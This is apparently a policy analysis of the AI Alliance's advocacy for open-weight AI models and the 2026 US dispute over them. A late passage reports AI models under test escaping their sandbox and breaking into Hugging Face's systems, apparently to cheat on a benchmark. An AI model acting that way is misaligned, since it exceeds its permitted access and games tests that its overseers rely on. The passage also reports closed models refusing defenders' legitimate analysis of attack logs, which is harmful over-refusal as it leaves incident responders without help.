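An export control on open weights would come close to a ban on publication, because weights on a public website are available almost everywhere. A company selling chips, by contrast, can supply customers in one country and refuse those in another. The AI Alliance argued that overly restrictive export policies would hurt American companies and would not stop rival countries from developing their own AI. It also expected American open models to shape international standards, because developers abroad would build on them.

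When the Alliance wrote this, federal rules already did not restrict open models. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had issued a rule on the spread of advanced AI that put export controls on model weights for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exempted models with published weights. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls and for exporting American AI, including models, to allies. It did not propose controls on open weights.

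This outcome matches the Alliance's request, but the Alliance had only asked the government to leave an existing exemption alone. The request was still more than a formality, because a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 to ban exports of AI technology to China could have covered published models. The Alliance also took a firmer position than in its recorded requests to NTIA, which were for evidence-based regulation. This time it opposed a whole kind of restriction, with no exception for models that tests show to be dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had wanted the government to prepare export controls for such models.

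#### A change of emphasis

In 2024 the Alliance warned NIST that the United States could fall behind countries with more open policies, and that less responsible developers would press ahead with models that do not align with "democratic values". That warning was one passage in a comment about managing misuse, but in 2025 American leadership became a main justification for the Alliance's whole program. The Alliance quoted Michael Kratsios, the nominee to run the office that had asked for the 2025 comments, on Chinese progress in technology, and cited an opinion article on whether China's open-source AI would end American supremacy.

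The comment to NIST did not discuss federal purchasing, the research resource or export controls. The 2025 comment left out marginal risk, which had been one of the NIST comment's central demands, and the argument that open models are safer because more people can inspect them. The comments differed partly because NIST had asked how to prevent misuse, while the White House wanted a strategy for AI. The change also suited an administration that wanted to remove barriers to AI development, and it left the Alliance with little to say about what should happen if an open model turned out to be dangerous.

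## A trade association and the 2026 dispute over open models

In June 2025, three months after it sent the White House its advice on AI strategy, the Alliance split into two non-profit corporations. One is a 501(c)(3) "research and education lab" that manages scientific and open-source projects. The other is a 501(c)(6) trade association set up for advocacy, industry standards and technology development (AI Alliance, 2025). These sections of the US tax code determine how much each body may lobby.

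### What each body may do

A 501(c)(3) organization is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but lobbying on legislation cannot be a substantial part of the charity's work, and the charity may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(6) organization is a business league, like a chamber of commerce. It can make lobbying its main activity if the lobbying serves its members' shared business interests. Companies can usually deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the share that pays for lobbying, as the AI Alliance warns on its membership page.

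The limit on lobbying by charities covers legislation but not agency guidance, so a charity could have sent the Alliance's comments to NTIA and NIST. The trade association makes more difference in Congress, where it can spend without limit to campaign for or against a bill. It might not appear in the public register of lobbyists, though, because federal law requires an organization to register only if an employee spends at least 20% of their working time lobbying for it and the costs exceed a set amount. A group can therefore brief congressional staff occasionally without registering.

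The Alliance has called the trade association the AI Open Technology and Advocacy Association, the Open Source AI Association and, on a help page, the AI Alliance Innovation Association. The trade association's membership page is headed "AI Alliance Association". Below, "the Association" means this body.

IBM and Meta each have a co-chair's seat on both boards. Anthony Annunziata, who directs open AI work at IBM, holds the IBM seats. The other directors of the Association are Christopher Nguyen, who runs the AI start-up Aitomatic, and Sean Hughes of the software company ServiceNow. The charity's board is less commercial, with directors from the benchmarking group MLCommons, the web archive Common Crawl and the data company BrightQuery, and a seat for the university ETH Zurich.

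It is unclear how active Meta still is. The 2025 announcement did not name Meta's representative, and the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still shows both Meta seats as "To be announced". The Association lists Meta as a member, so the company does not seem to have left, but Annunziata is the only co-chair either body has named. Yann LeCun is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, the Alliance's effort to build open models with partners around the world, but he left Meta in late 2025, so his role is not evidence that Meta takes part.

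### The Association's plans

The Association justifies its fees by describing a threat. "The other side is well-organized and well-funded", its AI Alliance membership page declares, without naming the other side, and regulation could "significantly block" open models. The dues are to pay for four policy programs in 2026 and 2027:

- a publicity campaign with expert spokespeople and public sign-on statements;
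- written explainers on policy questions;
- briefings for Congress, the administration and federal agencies;
- an "AI Policy Framework".

Companies that pay more get more say over policy. Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee and gold members get a vote for the committee, while silver members and start-ups get neither. This is ordinary for a trade association, but the Alliance's original policy group had promised to represent everyone who relies on open source. The two bodies share a target of more than $100 million for open data, models and agents. The membership page lists no separate budget for advocacy.

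The planned framework is meant to be a modern equivalent of the Clinton administration's 1997 "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce", which urged governments to let the private sector lead and to avoid undue restrictions on internet trade. The 1997 paper dealt mostly with issues such as taxes, payments, copyright and privacy, so it is a poor guide to handling a model that might help someone build a weapon and cannot be withdrawn after release. The Association describes its own framework in a single line, so the full version may still address these risks.

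The Association also advertised a fall event in Washington about how open source and open science can help the United States lead in AI models. The membership page lists no exact date or speakers, and no known report confirms that the event took place.

### Washington and the Chinese models

The federal dispute of 2026 began over Chinese open-weight models, which had become popular with American companies partly because they were cheap. On July 20, Axios reported that officials had repeatedly considered restricting them. According to a summary by PPC Land, a marketing news site, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a license. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.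 Officials worried about innovation had stopped these plans, but the rise of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had strengthened the case for restrictions.

About a week earlier, Semafor had reported that the White House had not ruled out an executive order on the subject. Officials also accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, according to TechRadar. Moonshot denied the accusation.

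None of these reported plans would have directly restricted the release of an American open model, but supporters of open weights feared that they would lead to such restrictions. One of Axios's unnamed sources said that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to officials. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

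### The July 24 letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published an open letter urging Washington not to crack down on open weights, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported. More than 270 had signed by August 3, according to Microsoft's hosted copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described OpenAI, along with Anthropic, as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

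The letter argues that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. It asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions". Like NTIA's "at this time", the word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, but the letter does not say under what conditions they would no longer be premature.

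Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect US AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or a foreign army from using them. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

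Both sides opposed a ban and favored targeted measures against improper distillation, so they were closer than the publicity suggested. They differed over whether openness makes AI safer. According to the letter, wide access would help researchers find flaws and develop safeguards. Amodei thought it was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly but a defense would take years. His proposal for mandatory tests is also more demanding than it may sound, because failing a test could be a reason not to release a model.

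Commercial interests may explain some of the disagreement. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's business model helps predict its position: Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while cheap open models put pressure on closed labs' prices. OpenAI and Google fit this explanation poorly because they signed despite selling mostly closed models.

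### The White House exemption and the House bill

In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. On August 4, the White House met with companies to go over the details. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said that the review would cover cybersecurity risks and would not apply to open models. The framework was not public.

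Other accounts described a narrower exemption. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that it covered only models made by US companies. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models could face review later if their capabilities jumped. The exemption therefore seems to depend on open models remaining less capable than closed ones. That resembles NTIA's idea of using closed models as an early warning, but the reports on the framework mention no thresholds or prepared responses like those NTIA wanted.

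Congress was considering more active support. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on August 27, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*. A House subcommittee took it up five days later along with eleven other bills, according to the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026). The subcommittee approved it and sent it to the full committee.

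The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the use of American open models, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards, risks to personal data, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The office's summary mentions no provision forbidding future restrictions on open weights, so the bill would give developers support but little legal protection.

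Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. The administration's enthusiasm for open-weight AI had limits. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported that the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include it.

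### What the Alliance itself did

Neither the Alliance nor the Association is among the letter's more than 270 signatories. IBM, Meta, Red Hat, ServiceNow, Intel, AMD, Dell and Hugging Face signed individually. Non-profits could also sign, as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation did. The Alliance has given no public reason for not signing. It may have been because a coalition with such varied members takes time to agree on a text, or because so many members were signing anyway.

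Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, none of which belonged to the Alliance at its launch, also signed the letter. For at least that week, the industry defended open weights mainly through a letter that did not carry the Alliance's name. Nvidia then started the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is separate from the AI Alliance, to promote open models in security.

The AI Alliance held a webinar on July 29, two days after Anthropic's reply. In its published takeaways, it compared AI to the internet of 1994, and today's closed models to the early online services that kept customers inside their own networks. It then presented the Association and Project Tapestry and invited people to join. The takeaways do not mention the letter, Chinese models or the White House review.

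The Alliance also has no known position on the Evans bill, whose sponsor named no supporting groups when announcing the vote. The Association promises briefings for Congress on its membership page, but the page lists no testimony or lobbying registration. A recruitment page would not normally include either, so their absence is weak evidence that the Association has done nothing. Still, the material it has published so far is not enough to credit it with the White House exemption or the subcommittee vote.

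Other trade groups have been more visible. On December 2, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* on an appeal by the Business Software Alliance, which had already told NTIA in 2024 to avoid restricting open models. The appeal emphasized lower costs for companies across industries, which is also one of the AI Alliance's main arguments.

The Alliance may find it harder to make the patriotic case for open models because its membership is international. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance* counts 205 organizations in 29 countries, and Project Tapestry is meant to help institutions abroad keep control of their own AI. The Evans bill supports only models that "U.S. persons" develop and release, so a model built jointly through Tapestry might not qualify.

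### A shorter lead

Open models have come closer to closed ones in cyber capability, where misuse could do serious damage. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in this area, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Most estimates given to NTIA in 2024 ranged from six months to a year and a half, but they concerned general performance, so they are not directly comparable.

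By the institute's estimate, if a closed model were released in January, an open model would match its hacking ability between May and August. If the government examined the closed model 30 days before release under the June order, it would have five to eight months to recognize a danger and respond. That is enough time to warn companies and patch some software, but not much time to write a rule. A US rule also would not bind a developer in China.

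Hedlin also notes that users can often easily remove an open model's safeguards, as they could with Llama 2. The consequences are greater now that models can do more. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and then used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on a benchmark, Axios reported. The incident showed the kind of ability that open models may have within months, with no developer able to shut them off. It is not evidence that open models had caused harm, because the models involved belonged to a closed lab.

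### Defenders and their tools

The same incident is also the best recent example in favor of open weights. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial closed models, but they refused because the logs looked like a security risk, so it used open models that it could run itself. A company cannot wait during a breach for a supplier to review its request, and it may not want to send sensitive logs to an outside company at all.

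How much this supports the general case for open models depends on how easy the problem is to fix. Closed developers could give approved security teams versions that refuse less. That would help large companies that arrange access in advance more than a small firm that discovers a breach without having done so, and both would still depend on the developer. The refusals also give some support to the case against open models. If closed models' safeguards are strict enough to stop Hugging Face, they presumably stop some attackers too, and an equally capable open model without safeguards would give those attackers the help that the safeguards block.

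In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk for software flaws, partly because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The Hugging Face case makes that assumption look less secure. It supports giving defenders open models, but also measuring again how much those models help attackers. One incident is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

There is even less evidence about biology. Amodei's argument about viruses is plausible, but it concerns how attack and defense work and includes no measurement of what open models can do. He said himself that testing should decide the question. The White House review is unlikely to answer it, since it reportedly deals with cybersecurity and leaves out open models.

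### Leaving the field to China

Hedlin reports that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese labs the global default for open weights. This strengthens the case against restricting American releases, because attackers would still have the Chinese models while American researchers and companies would lose the domestic alternative. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models as well would be a "big problem for doing research".

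The argument is much weaker against testing. An American developer that tests a model before publishing its weights may lose a few weeks, but it does not have to leave the market unless the results are bad. A better supply of American models also does not make the Chinese ones safer, because an attacker can pick whichever model is most useful. Hedlin concludes that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, which requires more than publishing additional models. The Evans bill would have the Commerce Department assess the safeguards of leading foreign models. According to his office, the department would also compare them with American open models on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, but not on safety.
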